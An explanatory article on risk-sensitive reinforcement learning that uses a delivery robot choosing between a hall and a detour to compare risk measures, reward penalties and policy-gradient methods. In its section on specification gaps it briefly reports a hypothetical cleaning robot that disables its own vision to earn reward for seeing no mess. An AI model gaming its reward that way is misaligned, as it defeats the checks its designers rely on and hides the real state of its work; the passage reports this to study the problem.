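# Steering reinforcement learning agents by giving their worst outcomes more weight

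## Reward, return and the spread of outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At every step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a new state and a number, the reward. An episode is one complete run of the task. The agent's policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

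The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode. Many algorithms discount it by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The same policy rarely earns the same return twice, because the environment is partly random and the policy may be too. Each policy therefore has a return distribution, which gives the returns it can produce and the probability of each.

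Standard reinforcement learning reduces that distribution to its average and looks for the policy with the highest average. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) describes this as treating all collected experiences equally. An agent that judges policies this way is usually called risk-neutral. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average with another rule, usually one that gives bad episodes more weight.

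A delivery robot has to carry parcels across an office building, either through a busy hall or by a detour. The hall gives a return of 10 if the robot hits nothing, but with probability 0.05 it has a collision, and the penalty brings the return for that episode down to −20. The detour always gives 8. The hall's average return is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5, more than the detour's 8, so a risk-neutral robot crosses the hall and collides in about one delivery in twenty. This is reasonable if −20 correctly reflects how bad a collision is and the owner plans thousands of deliveries. An owner who is less sure of that number, or who cannot tolerate a bad day, may well prefer the detour.

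### Changing the reward

Increasing the collision penalty is one way to make the robot take the detour. If a collision scores −31 instead of −20, the route through the hall has an average return of 7.95, and even a risk-neutral robot takes the detour. Setting the penalty is easy when the designer knows in advance what the robot might hit and how often.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine an agent that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the agent is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. A negative reward for breaking the vase fixes that one case, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and the designer can hardly list everything an agent might damage. Breaking the vase is a side effect, meaning a change the agent makes to its surroundings that its task does not require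 and its designer does not want. This definition excludes changes the task requires, even irreversible ones. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs even though that is as irreversible as breaking a vase.

Their remedy is a general penalty, so that nobody has to write the list. At each step the agent receives r − β·d, where r is the task reward, d measures how far the current state is from a baseline state, and β is the penalty's weight. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the little time the agent would save by walking through the vase, but not the large reward for the omelette.

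The agent's behaviour then depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In a toy sushi restaurant environment, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent can earn a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken anyway. Krakovna and colleagues found a combination of baseline and distance measure that avoids both behaviours, though they do not claim to have solved the problem. Rewriting a reward takes skill and can introduce new faults.

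### Changing how returns combine

The alternative is to leave the rewards unchanged and change the risk measure, which is the rule that turns a return distribution into a score. The designer looks for the policy that maximises ρ(Z), where Z is the random return under that policy and ρ is the risk measure (*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, 2025). The simplest risk measure is the plain average. A common cautious choice, conditional value at risk, averages the return over only the worst few per cent of episodes.

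Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, give a small example in which putting more weight on low returns changes the agent's choice. The agent can play safe, for a reward of 0, or gamble, for a reward of 1 and a 1% chance of falling into a state that gives a reward of −10 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from that state is −100. The expected return is about 0.917 for the gamble and about 0.826 for the safe action, which is positive only because the agent can still gamble one step later, so a risk-neutral agent gambles. Thoppe and colleagues then keep the rewards the same but use an exponential utility, which magnifies low returns. The value of the gamble drops to about −47.59 and the value of the safe action is 0, so the agent plays safe.

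Charging the robot 31 for a collision had the same effect as giving its worst outcomes more weight, but *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the two methods are different in general. The paper starts from a preference that many people would share, for a policy that reliably earns 5 over one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this with a concave utility function, a curve that flattens as the total rises, so that going from 5 to 11 is worth less than going from 0 to 5. To express the same preference by editing the reward, a designer could try to write a new step-by-step reward whose total always equals that curve applied to the old total.

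For a discount factor of at least 0.5, which covers nearly all practice, changing a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot add risk aversion without also changing how the return ranks histories. If two such reward functions have returns G₁ and G₂ that put all possible histories in the same order, then G₁ = b·G₂ + a for some constants a and b, with b positive. Both returns therefore give the same ranking of policies by average return. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, and a reward based only on the current state and action does not reflect that amount.

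The proof covers every conceivable history, including those that a given environment makes impossible. In one small environment with known odds, an edited reward can produce the desired behaviour, which is why −31 worked. But −31 was chosen to fit a 5% collision rate. In a building where the robot hits something in only 2% of crossings, the same reward gives the hall an average of 9.18, so the robot chooses the hall again. Skalse and Abate criticise such rewards in general because the designer needs a detailed understanding of the environment to construct them, and because they do not induce the same behaviour in other environments.

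Reweighting outcomes is much older than deep learning. Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, trace control with exponential costs back to work by Howard and Matheson in 1972, and their paper is part of continuing work to prove how fast such methods learn from data. Distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the whole return distribution of each action, has forerunners in the 1970s and 1980s. It took its modern form when Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, used it to reach state-of-the-art scores on Atari games. Their agent still picked actions by average return, but Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, report growing use of the approach for risk-sensitive objectives in safety-critical fields.

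### When the reward leaves something out

So far, the reward has accounted for the collision. If it didn't, the robot would still earn 10 for a quick delivery, whatever it broke in the hall.

| Route | Return | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, reward records the collision | 10 with probability 0.95, −20 with probability 0.05 | 8.5 |
| Hall, breakage missing from the reward | 10 every time | 10 |
| Detour | 8 every time | 8 |

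The robot does the same amount of damage in both rows. The −20 in the first row is recorded harm, which lowers the reward when it happens. The damage in the second row is unrecorded harm.

Unrecorded harm is one kind of specification gap, a difference between what the reward function scores and what its designer wants. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) deliberately built such gaps into a set of small test environments. Each environment has a reward function, which the agent observes, and a hidden performance function, which represents what the designer wants. The paper calls a problem one of robustness when the two functions agree and one of specification when they differ. In one environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. A box stands in the way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner from which nobody can retrieve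 it. The performance function deducts 10 points for that, but the reward function deducts nothing. Two learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, collected the visible reward quite well once tuned, but did badly on the hidden measure wherever it differed from the reward. Leike and colleagues expected this because neither algorithm had any mechanism for handling the problem.

Side effects and specification gaps overlap but are not the same. A collision is a side effect, but there is no specification gap if the reward function penalizes it correctly. Amodei and colleagues describe a different kind of gap, in which a cleaning robot is rewarded for the wrong thing. It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision. A gap can also be partial. If the designer would subtract 200 for a collision but the reward function subtracts 20, the collision is penalized at a tenth of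 the intended amount.

Markowitz and colleagues note that Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI, logs adverse events but leaves them out of its reward function. Their method for training without a separate limit on these events adds a penalty for them to the reward, so somebody changes the reward before any reweighting starts.

If the reward is left unchanged, reweighting has a low return to act on only when the harm is recorded. In the unrecorded variant, the return is 10 for the hall and 8 for the alternative, so any sensible rule that uses only those returns will favor the hall.

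### Four sources of spread

Giving the worst outcomes more weight only matters if outcomes differ. They can differ for four reasons: randomness in the environment and the policy, uncertainty about the environment, uncertainty about the right reward, and variation among training situations. What counts as a bad outcome depends on why the outcomes differ.

The 5% in the hall comes from chance. The robot does the same thing in twenty episodes, and in about one of them somebody steps out of a doorway; that episode is the bad outcome. Bellemare and colleagues separate three sources of this randomness: the immediate reward, the move to the next state and action, and the return that follows from there. A policy that picks its actions at random adds to the spread. More experience lets the robot estimate the odds better, but it does not remove the randomness.

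Bellemare and colleagues stress that their return distribution does not include the agent's ignorance of its environment. A robot that has crossed the hall only ten times has about a 60% chance of never having hit anything (0.95 to the tenth power), and in that case a return distribution learned from those crossings would show a steady 10. To represent what it does not know, the robot needs several candidate models of the hall. If it gives equal odds to a hall with no collisions and a hall with collisions in 10% of crossings, the average returns under the two models are 10 and 7, and the overall average is again 8.5. A risk-neutral robot would consider only the overall average, while a cautious robot would give more weight to the model that averages 7. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes a similar approach, applying an exponential utility to a belief over models.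 This spread shrinks with further crossings, because the robot learns which hall it is in.

The robot may also not know the right reward. There may be cables on the floor of the hall that the designer's reward does not cover. Driving over them could be harmless or as bad as a collision, depending on what the designer wants. The robot cannot learn which by crossing the hall more often if its reward never depends on the cables. Amodei and colleagues suggest giving the agent a probability distribution over reward functions in which random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good. Leike and colleagues point to a Bayesian method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, in which the agent treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one and acts cautiously where the stated reward is ambiguous. They call its results on toy problems promising. The bad outcome here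 is a possible reward function under which the policy scores badly.

Finally, training usually covers many situations. A company might train its robot in thirty buildings, one of which has a hall that is always packed. The robot can do fine on average but terribly in that building, and a trainer can respond by giving the building more weight or more practice. Safety Gym builds in this variety by randomising the positions of goals and obstacles. When Markowitz and colleagues rank whole episodes by total reward, they can't tell from the total alone whether an episode is near the bottom because the layout was hard or because the robot was unlucky on an easy one.

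## Risk measures that give bad outcomes more weight

This section compares the main risk measures using the robot's two routes. The hall returns 10 in 95% of episodes and −20 in the other 5%, while the detour always returns 8. Every measure in this section is law-invariant, meaning that it gives the same score to any two routes with the same return distribution, whatever the robot does along the way. Most of the measures come from finance and insurance, where authors usually count losses, so a high number is bad. The formulas here use returns instead, with signs flipped where necessary.

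### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) at risk level α is the highest return among the worst fraction α of outcomes. More exactly, it is the smallest number z for which the probability of a return of z or less is at least α. In the hall, collisions make up the worst 5% of episodes, so VaR is −20 at α = 0.05 and 10 at any higher α. A robot that maximises VaR at α = 0.1 crosses the hall, because 10 is greater than 8.

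The agent would cross just as readily if a collision returned −2,000, because VaR marks where the worst 10% of outcomes ends and doesn't measure how bad those outcomes are. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, call VaR the industry standard and warn that it can miss considerable risks beyond its threshold. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) reports that in 2012 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, was looking into replacing VaR with conditional value at risk.

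Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which bankers also call expected shortfall, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The definition needs some care when returns come in lumps, as the robot's do. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, define CVaR for continuous distributions as the average of the returns below VaR. Applied to the hall at α = 0.1, that rule would average the returns below 10 and give −20, which covers only 5% of episodes. Including the returns equal to 10 would cover all of them and give 8.5. To cover exactly 10%, take the 5% of episodes with a collision and add another 5% from those without:

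CVaR = (0.05 × (−20) + 0.05 × 10) / 0.1 = −5.

Föllmer and Weber's definition gives this answer directly, because it averages VaR over every level from 0 up to α.

For any α of at least 0.05, the same calculation gives the hall a CVaR of 10 − 1.5/α. That is 8.5 at α = 1, where CVaR is the plain average, 7 at α = 0.5, and −20 at α = 0.05. It stays at −20 for all smaller α. The hall and the detour tie at α = 0.75, and below that the robot takes the detour. A little caution is enough to change its choice because the hall's average return is only half a point higher. If a collision returned −2,000, the hall's CVaR at α = 0.1 would be −995.

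To measure how cautious people are, Gagne and Dayan fitted a separate α to each of 792 participants in a two-stage gambling task with drifting odds. For about 40% of them, a model with α below 1 fitted better than one based on averages, and many of those people had a fitted α below 0.2.

### Weighting returns by rank

CVaR gives equal weight to everything in the worst fraction and none to the rest. A distortion function w lets the weights change more gradually. It maps a cumulative probability between 0 and 1 to another, rising from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. If the possible returns are sorted from worst to best and Fᵢ is the probability of getting the i-th return or a lower one, the i-th return receives the weight w(Fᵢ) − w(Fᵢ₋₁) in place of its true probability. The risk measure is the weighted sum of the returns. According to *Distortion risk measures of step-weighted distribution* (2026),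 Wang introduced this family to insurance mathematics, taking the idea of a distortion function from the economist Yaari's theory of choice.

The hall has two returns, so its value depends only on the weight w(0.05) given to the collision. That value is 10 − 30·w(0.05), which falls below the detour's once the weight exceeds 1/15, or about 0.067.

| Risk measure | Weight on the collision | Value of the hall |
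|---|---|---|
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 0.05 | 8.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Wang, η = 0.5 | 0.126 | 6.2 |
| Half average, half CVaR at α = 0.1 | 0.275 | 1.75 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0.5 | −5 |

Wang's own distortion function is w(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + η), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and η sets the degree of caution. It converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, moves that position by η and converts it back. The collision's probability of 0.05 corresponds to −1.645, and adding 0.5 gives −1.145, which converts back to a weight of 0.126. Markowitz and colleagues train agents with η = 0.5 as their pessimistic setting and η = −0.5 as an optimistic one. The optimistic setting would reduce the collision's weight to 0.016 and give the hall a value of 9.5. With η = 0 the measure is the plain average. The robot switches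 to the detour when η reaches about 0.14.

Unlike CVaR, Wang's measure always gives good episodes some weight. At η = 0.5, the worst 1% of episodes get 3.4% of the weight and the best half get 31%. CVaR at α = 0.1 gives the best half no weight, so it scores two policies the same if they differ only in how well their ordinary episodes go.

*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) uses the opposite sign convention for Wang's formula, so a negative η makes the agent cautious. The sign changes because the paper uses the formula as the inverse of a distortion function. The agent draws a number τ uniformly between 0 and 1, transforms it with the formula, and looks up the return at the resulting position in the distribution. A negative η lowers τ, so the agent sees low returns more often. This notation also changes how CVaR is written, from p/α to ατ, but it is the same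 measure.

Spectral risk measures are the consistently cautious members of the family. *Statistical inference and hypotheses testing of risk averse stochastic programs* (2016) writes them as

ρ(Z) = ∫₀¹ σ(τ) F⁻¹(τ) dτ,

where F⁻¹(τ) is the return at position τ in the sorted distribution and σ(τ) is the weight at that position. The weights are non-negative and integrate to 1. In terms of returns, σ must never rise as τ goes from the worst outcome to the best, so a better outcome never gets more weight per unit of probability than a worse one. Since σ is the slope of w, this means that w is steepest at the start and then flattens. CVaR and Wang's measure with a positive η qualify. VaR does not, because its w stays at 0 until α and then jumps to 1, which puts all the weight on one position and none on anything worse.

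Spectral measures are mixtures of CVaR at different risk levels, as Föllmer and Weber explain. The mixture in the table gives half its weight to the average, which is CVaR at α = 1, and half to CVaR at α = 0.1. A designer might use this mixture to guard against disasters without ignoring ordinary performance.

### Weighting returns by size

The entropic risk measure bases the weights on the returns themselves. With a coefficient λ above zero, its formula is

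ρ(Z) = −(1/λ) ln E[exp(−λZ)].

At λ = 0.1, a return that is 10 points lower gets about 2.7 times as much weight relative to its probability. For the hall, the expectation is 0.95 × e⁻¹ + 0.05 × e² = 0.719. Dividing its logarithm, −0.33, by −λ gives the hall a value of about 3.3, so the robot takes the detour. It already switches at a λ of about 0.02. According to Föllmer and Weber, the measure approaches the average return as λ goes to zero and the worst possible return as λ grows.

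If the collision return is lowered from −20 to −50, the hall's average drops by 1.5 points and its CVaR at α = 0.1 drops by 15, half of the 30-point decrease. The entropic value drops by almost 24, from 3.3 to −20.5, because the weight it gives a return grows quickly as that return gets lower.

Cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, describes how people choose, and it changes both sizes and weights. Returns count as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In the version that Markowitz and colleagues train on, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25·x^0.88, so a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. Probabilities go through the function

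w(p) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)^(1/k),

with k = 0.61 for losses and 0.69 for gains. This function raises small probabilities at both ends of the distribution. A 5% chance of the worst loss counts as 13%, and a 5% chance of the best gain counts as 11%.

With the detour's 8 as the reference point, the hall offers a gain of 2 or a loss of 28 and scores about −4.0. The detour scores 0, so the robot again avoids the hall. Now suppose a loading bay returns 6 in most episodes and 36 in one out of twenty. It averages 7.5, less than the detour, so no spectral measure would prefer it. But if the robot has become used to 6 and takes that as its reference point, the loading bay scores about 2.2 and the detour about 1.8, so the robot chooses the loading bay. A designer who only wants caution therefore can't rely on a faithful model of human choice to produce it.

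The formula's effect also depends on where a program applies it. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the same weighting function to change the positions its agent samples, as with the reversed Wang formula, and reports that this reduces the influence of the extremes.

### Coherence

With so many rules available, it helps to ask what a reasonable one should satisfy. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and called any measure that has them coherent. For returns, the properties are these:

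- If one policy does at least as well as another in every possible case, it does not score lower.
- Adding a fixed amount to every return adds the same amount to the score.
- Multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- Two ventures together score at least as much as the sum of their separate scores.

The last property says that pooling risks should never look harmful, because good luck in one venture can offset bad luck in another. VaR violates it. At α = 0.1, a single crossing of the hall has a VaR of 10, because the chance of a collision is below 10%. Three crossings judged separately therefore total 30. But three independent crossings have a 14% chance of at least one collision, which is above 10%, so the VaR of their combined return is 0, and pooling looks harmful. CVaR gives −5 for each crossing, or −15 in all, and about −2.2 for the combined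 return, so pooling looks beneficial, as it should.

Spectral measures have all four properties. The entropic measure lacks the third, and this matters in reinforcement learning because the units of reward are often arbitrary. With λ = 0.01, the hall is worth 8.27 and the robot crosses it. If an engineer multiplies every reward by 10 and leaves λ unchanged, the hall is worth 33 and the detour 80, so the robot takes the detour. Anyone who uses the entropic measure on rewards therefore has to choose λ and the reward scale together. But Föllmer and Weber, writing about money, question whether a position should stay acceptable however much an investor scales it up, and they prefer a weaker standard, which the entropic measure meets.

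Gagne and Dayan point out that cumulative prospect theory is not coherent either. They add that variance, another popular measure of risk, changes non-linearly with the units of reward.

### An opponent who changes the odds

A second description of coherent measures makes their caution easier to judge. *A Uniform-grid Discretization Algorithm for Stochastic Control with Risk Constraints* (2015) summarises the result that a coherent measure is a plain average under the worst probabilities in some permitted set. It is as if an opponent waited until the robot had picked a route and then changed the odds, within limits, to make the average return as low as possible.

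For CVaR, the opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, and the probabilities must still add up to 1. At α = 0.1 the limit is 10, so the opponent raises the chance of a collision from 0.05 to 0.5. The average is then 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 10 = −5, the same as before. The detour has only one outcome, so the opponent cannot change its average. At α = 0.05 the limit is 20, which lets the opponent make a collision certain.

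Other spectral measures limit the opponent differently. If the distortion function w starts steep and flattens, the opponent can raise the probability of an event from p to at most w(p). Under Wang's measure with η = 0.5, it can raise the probability of a collision in the hall to at most 0.126. According to *Robust Optimal Control Using Conditional RiskMappings in Infinite Horizon* (2018), every law-invariant coherent measure is the worst case over a set of mixtures of CVaR, so the opponent first chooses a mixture and then the probabilities.

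The entropic measure sets no fixed limit. The opponent can pick any odds but has to pay for moving away from the true ones. The price is (1/λ) times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

ρ(Z) = min over Q of { E_Q[Z] + (1/λ) H(Q|P) },

where P is the true distribution, Q is the opponent's and H is the relative entropy. At λ = 0.1, the opponent's best move is to raise the chance of a collision to about 0.51. This lowers the average to −5.4, but it costs 8.7, and the total is again 3.3. Making the collision certain would lower the average to −20 at a cost of 30, for a total of about 10, so the opponent stops well short of that.

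This description connects caution about chance with distrust of the estimated odds. A robot that uses CVaR at α = 0.1 scores the hall exactly as a risk-neutral robot would score a hall where half of all crossings end in a collision. The score therefore allows for the owner having underestimated the collision rate by up to a factor of ten.

However, the opponent cannot make an impossible outcome possible. Multiplying a probability of zero by ten leaves it at zero, and giving an impossible outcome any probability makes the relative entropy infinite. If the return distribution contains no collisions because the robot has never had one, no setting of α or λ will add one. The opponent also gains nothing from making damage more likely if the reward omits that damage, because the return is the same with or without it.

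### Is this a change of reward in disguise?

A larger collision penalty also sent the robot round by the detour, so it is fair to ask whether a risk measure is just another way to rewrite the reward. A formula for CVaR from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, makes it possible to answer this precisely. In terms of returns it is

CVaR(Z) = max over c of { c − E[(c − Z)₊] / α }.

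Here c is a threshold, and (c − Z)₊ is the amount by which the return falls short of it, or zero if the return is higher. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed continuous distributions for simplicity, but Föllmer and Weber give a version that also covers discrete ones like the robot's. With α = 0.1 and c = 10, the hall has a shortfall of 30 with probability 0.05, so its average shortfall is 1.5. Dividing by α gives 15, and subtracting that from c gives −5. Any other threshold gives a lower value: c = 0 gives −10 and c = 20 gives −95. The best threshold, 10, is the VaR at that risk level.

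If c is fixed, the expression is an ordinary average of adjusted returns. Every return above c counts as c, and each point by which a return falls short of c subtracts 1/α points from c. Rockafellar and Uryasev, who were working on investment portfolios, proved that one can optimize the decision and the threshold c together. The resulting decision has the best attainable CVaR, and the resulting threshold is typically that decision's VaR.

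The suspicion is partly right, because somebody who already knew the right threshold for a given building could give the robot the bent return as its reward at the end of each episode and train it as a risk-neutral agent. Even then, this reward depends on the total for the whole episode, so the robot would have to keep track of what it has collected so far. Skalse and Abate prove that no reward based only on the current state and action can have the same effect for all possible histories.

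The harder problem is that the best threshold depends on the policy. If the designer sets c = 10, the best threshold for the hall, the detour scores 10 − 2/0.1 = −10 and the hall scores −5. If the designer sets c = 8, the best threshold for the detour, the detour scores 8 and the hall scores −6. Only c = 8 leads to the correct choice, but the designer can't know to use it without already knowing that the detour is the better route.

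The right threshold also changes with the surroundings. Suppose the company moves the robot to a larger building, where longer trips lower every return by 5. The hall now returns 5 or −25, and the detour returns 3. CVaR at α = 0.1 is −10 for the hall and 3 for the detour, so a robot trained on CVaR still takes the detour. But for a robot trained on the bent return with c = 8, all returns are now below the threshold, on the straight part of the curve, where the robot is effectively risk-neutral. The hall scores −37 and the detour −42, so this robot goes back to taking the hall and colliding in one delivery out of twenty.

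This reflects a difference between two theories of choice. Expected utility, the older one, transforms only the returns. It scores a policy by Σ pᵢ·u(zᵢ), where u is a fixed curve, so the contribution of a return of 5 depends only on its value and its probability. Yaari's dual theory instead changes the probabilities according to the rank of each return, so a return of 5 counts heavily if it is among the worst the policy can produce and lightly if it is among the best. Distortion measures, including CVaR, follow the dual theory. The general objective of Markowitz and colleagues allows both a utility function u and a distortion function w, and cumulative prospect theory uses both.

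Weighting by rank keeps the robot cautious when all returns shift or change scale, but it can reverse the robot's preference between two routes even when neither route changes. At α = 0.7, the hall has a CVaR of 7.86, so the robot prefers the detour, which returns 8. If half of all orders instead go to the room next door, which returns 12 and involves neither route, the robot must still choose a route for the other half. Planning with the hall now gives a CVaR of 9.5 and planning with the detour gives 9.14, so the robot prefers the hall. The next-door orders rank highest, so all the hall crossings fall within the worst 70% of outcomes, where the robot weights good and bad crossings equally. An agent that maximises expected utility cannot reverse its preference in this way, because the next-door orders add the same amount to the expected utility of both plans.

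Föllmer and Weber show that the entropic measure ranks gambles exactly as expected utility does with the utility function −exp(−λz), then converts the result back into units of return. The utility function is the same for every policy, so there is no threshold to find, and lowering every return by 5 leaves the robot's choice unchanged. Among strictly increasing, continuous utility functions, only this one and the straight line, which gives the plain average, have this last property, a result they trace to Bruno de Finetti in 1931.

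## Reweighting whole episodes during training

Training needs a way to raise the number that a risk measure assigns to a policy. In policy gradient methods, the policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. For each action the agent took, one can calculate the change in the network's parameters that would make that action more likely. Adding these changes over an episode gives a direction, S, that makes the episode's actions more likely. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, multiplies each episode's S by its return, averages over a batch of episodes and moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction. On average, this step follows the slope of the expected return, as Markowitz and Staley (2023) show in *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization*. S averages to zero because the probabilities of all episodes add up to 1 and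 cannot all rise together. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every return therefore doesn't change the expected step, and a baseline near the average return makes the steps much less noisy.

Suppose the delivery robot takes each route half the time, and its only parameter is the probability of taking the detour. S is 2 for an episode on the detour and −2 for an episode in the hall. The expected step is 0.5 × 2 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 × 8.5 = −0.5, so a risk-neutral robot gradually learns to take the hall more often.

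### Ranking episodes by return

Markowitz and colleagues make the robot more cautious by changing how much each episode contributes to the step. Their method has five stages:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of N complete episodes.
2. Sort the episodes by return, from the worst (i = 1) to the best (i = N).
3. Give episode i the weight w′(i/N) + w′((i−1)/N), where w′ is the slope of the distortion function w, and rescale the weights over the batch.
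4. Multiply the ordinary update for every step of episode i by that weight.
5. Limit how far the policy can move, and reuse the same batch for several small steps.

For the plain average, w′ is 1 everywhere and all episodes count equally. For CVaR at α = 0.1 and a batch of 30, only about the three worst episodes count. Wang's measure with η = 0.5 is gentler: the second-worst of 30 episodes gets about five times the weight of the second-best. (Its slope is infinite at 0, so a program needs a special rule for the very worst episode.)

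The "ordinary update" in the fourth stage uses advantages instead of whole returns. An action's advantage is how much better things went after it than a learned value function had predicted. The rank weight for an episode multiplies the advantage of every step in it. If the robot steers neatly around a pillar and then hits a person, the turn can still have a positive advantage, and the update reinforces it more strongly than it would have in an episode that ended well.

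The fifth stage resembles Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm. PPO compares the new probability of each action with the old one and stops rewarding changes beyond a factor of 1 ± ε, with ε usually around 0.2. Markowitz and colleagues apply the same limit to the logarithm of the probability:

L = min{ A·log π_new, A·log(clip(π_new/π_old, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·π_old) },

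where A is the advantage and "clip" forces the ratio to stay between the two limits. Once an action with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, or one with a negative advantage 20% less likely, the batch pushes it no further. Training on the batch also stops early if the new policy as a whole has drifted too far from the old one.

A second version of the algorithm, CRiSP (Constrained, Risk-Sensitive Proximal policy optimization), handles costs separately from rewards. Its treatment of costs comes from an earlier method, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization. The designer sets a limit L on the average cost per episode, and the agent trains on reward minus β times cost. After each batch, CRiSP replaces β with β + κ(C − L), where C is the measured cost and κ is a small step size. The penalty grows when cost is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. One value function predicts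 future reward and another predicts future cost, and the rank weights work as before.

With CRiSP, the designer doesn't have to guess the size of the penalty, but someone still has to define what counts as a cost. The limit applies to the average, so the constraint alone doesn't rule out a policy with many clean episodes and a few terrible ones.

### The exact gradient

Whether the rank weights really maximise the chosen risk measure is a separate question, and answering it takes the exact gradient. The value of a policy under a distortion function is ρ = ∫ z dw(F(z)), where F(z) is the probability of a return of z or less. If M is the highest possible return, integration by parts turns this into

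ρ = M − ∫ w(F(z)) dz,

where the integral runs over all possible returns up to M. The policy now appears only inside F, so differentiating with respect to the policy's parameters gives

∇ρ = −∫ w′(F(z)) ∇F(z) dz.

F(z) is itself an average, namely the expected value of a quantity that is 1 if the return is z or less and 0 otherwise. The ordinary policy gradient therefore applies to it, and ∇F(z) is the expected value of S with all episodes above z counted as zero. Putting this in and collecting the terms that belong to each episode gives

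∇ρ = E[S·A(Z)], with A(x) = −∫ₓᴹ w′(F(z)) dz.

This method uses A(x) where REINFORCE uses the return. A(x) measures the gap between an episode's return x and the best possible return M, weighting each part of the gap by the slope w′ at the corresponding rank. For the plain average, the slope is 1, so A(x) is x − M, the return minus a constant.

For CVaR the slope is 1/α below the VaR and 0 above it, so the weight on an episode with return x is −(VaR − x)₊/α. This weight is zero for episodes above the VaR and negative for those below it, in proportion to how far they fall short, so the update makes whatever the agent did in the episodes below the VaR less likely.

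*Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures* (Vijayan and Prashanth, 2021) proves the general formula for smooth distortion functions and shows how to estimate it. The estimator sorts a batch of m episodes by return. For each gap between neighbouring returns, it multiplies the size of the gap by w′(i/m) and by the sum of S over all the episodes below the gap. An episode's contribution therefore depends on the returns of the episodes ranked above it. The estimate is biased because ranks in a finite batch only approximate the true ranks, but its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

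Their guarantees require w to have bounded slope and curvature. CVaR fails this because its slope jumps at α, and Wang's measure fails it because its slope is infinite at 0. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) had already derived CVaR's gradient directly in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*. Their method sorts N episodes by return, takes the return at position αN (rounded up) as the estimate of VaR, and averages S × (return − VaR) over the episodes up to that position. The bias of this gradient estimate is at most of order 1/√N. The method is still standard, and Luo and Delage (2026) start from the same formula in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*.

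When the robot takes each route half the time, 2.5% of episodes end in a collision, 50% return 8 and 47.5% return 10. At α = 0.1 the VaR is 8, so a collision gets the weight −(8 + 20)/0.1 = −280 and every other episode gets zero. The expected step towards the detour is 0.025 × (−2) × (−280) = 14.

One can check this without a policy gradient. If the robot takes the hall with probability h, collisions make up a fraction 0.05h of all episodes, and the rest of the worst 10% are episodes that return 8. The robot's CVaR is therefore 8 − 14h, which falls by 14 for each unit of h. At h = 0.5, the CVaR is 1.

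### Where the exact gradient leads

Following even an exact gradient doesn't guarantee the best policy. The formula 8 − 14h holds only while h is below about 0.947. Above that, detours and collisions make up less than 10% of episodes, so the VaR rises to 10 and the CVaR becomes 5h − 10. The CVaR then increases with h, so following the gradient makes the robot use the hall more, even though the CVaR is highest at h = 0.

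If a robot goes through the hall on 97% of its deliveries, the update treats a detour as a bad episode with a weight of −20, because the detour returns 8 instead of the usual 10. Switching one delivery to the detour gains 15 by avoiding a 5% chance of a collision with a weight of −300, but loses 20 from the detour's own weight. The exact gradient therefore pushes the robot to use the hall all the time, for a CVaR of −5, although always taking the detour would give 8. Accordingly, Tamar and colleagues prove convergence only to a local optimum. A designer who starts from a policy already trained on average return could easily run into this problem.

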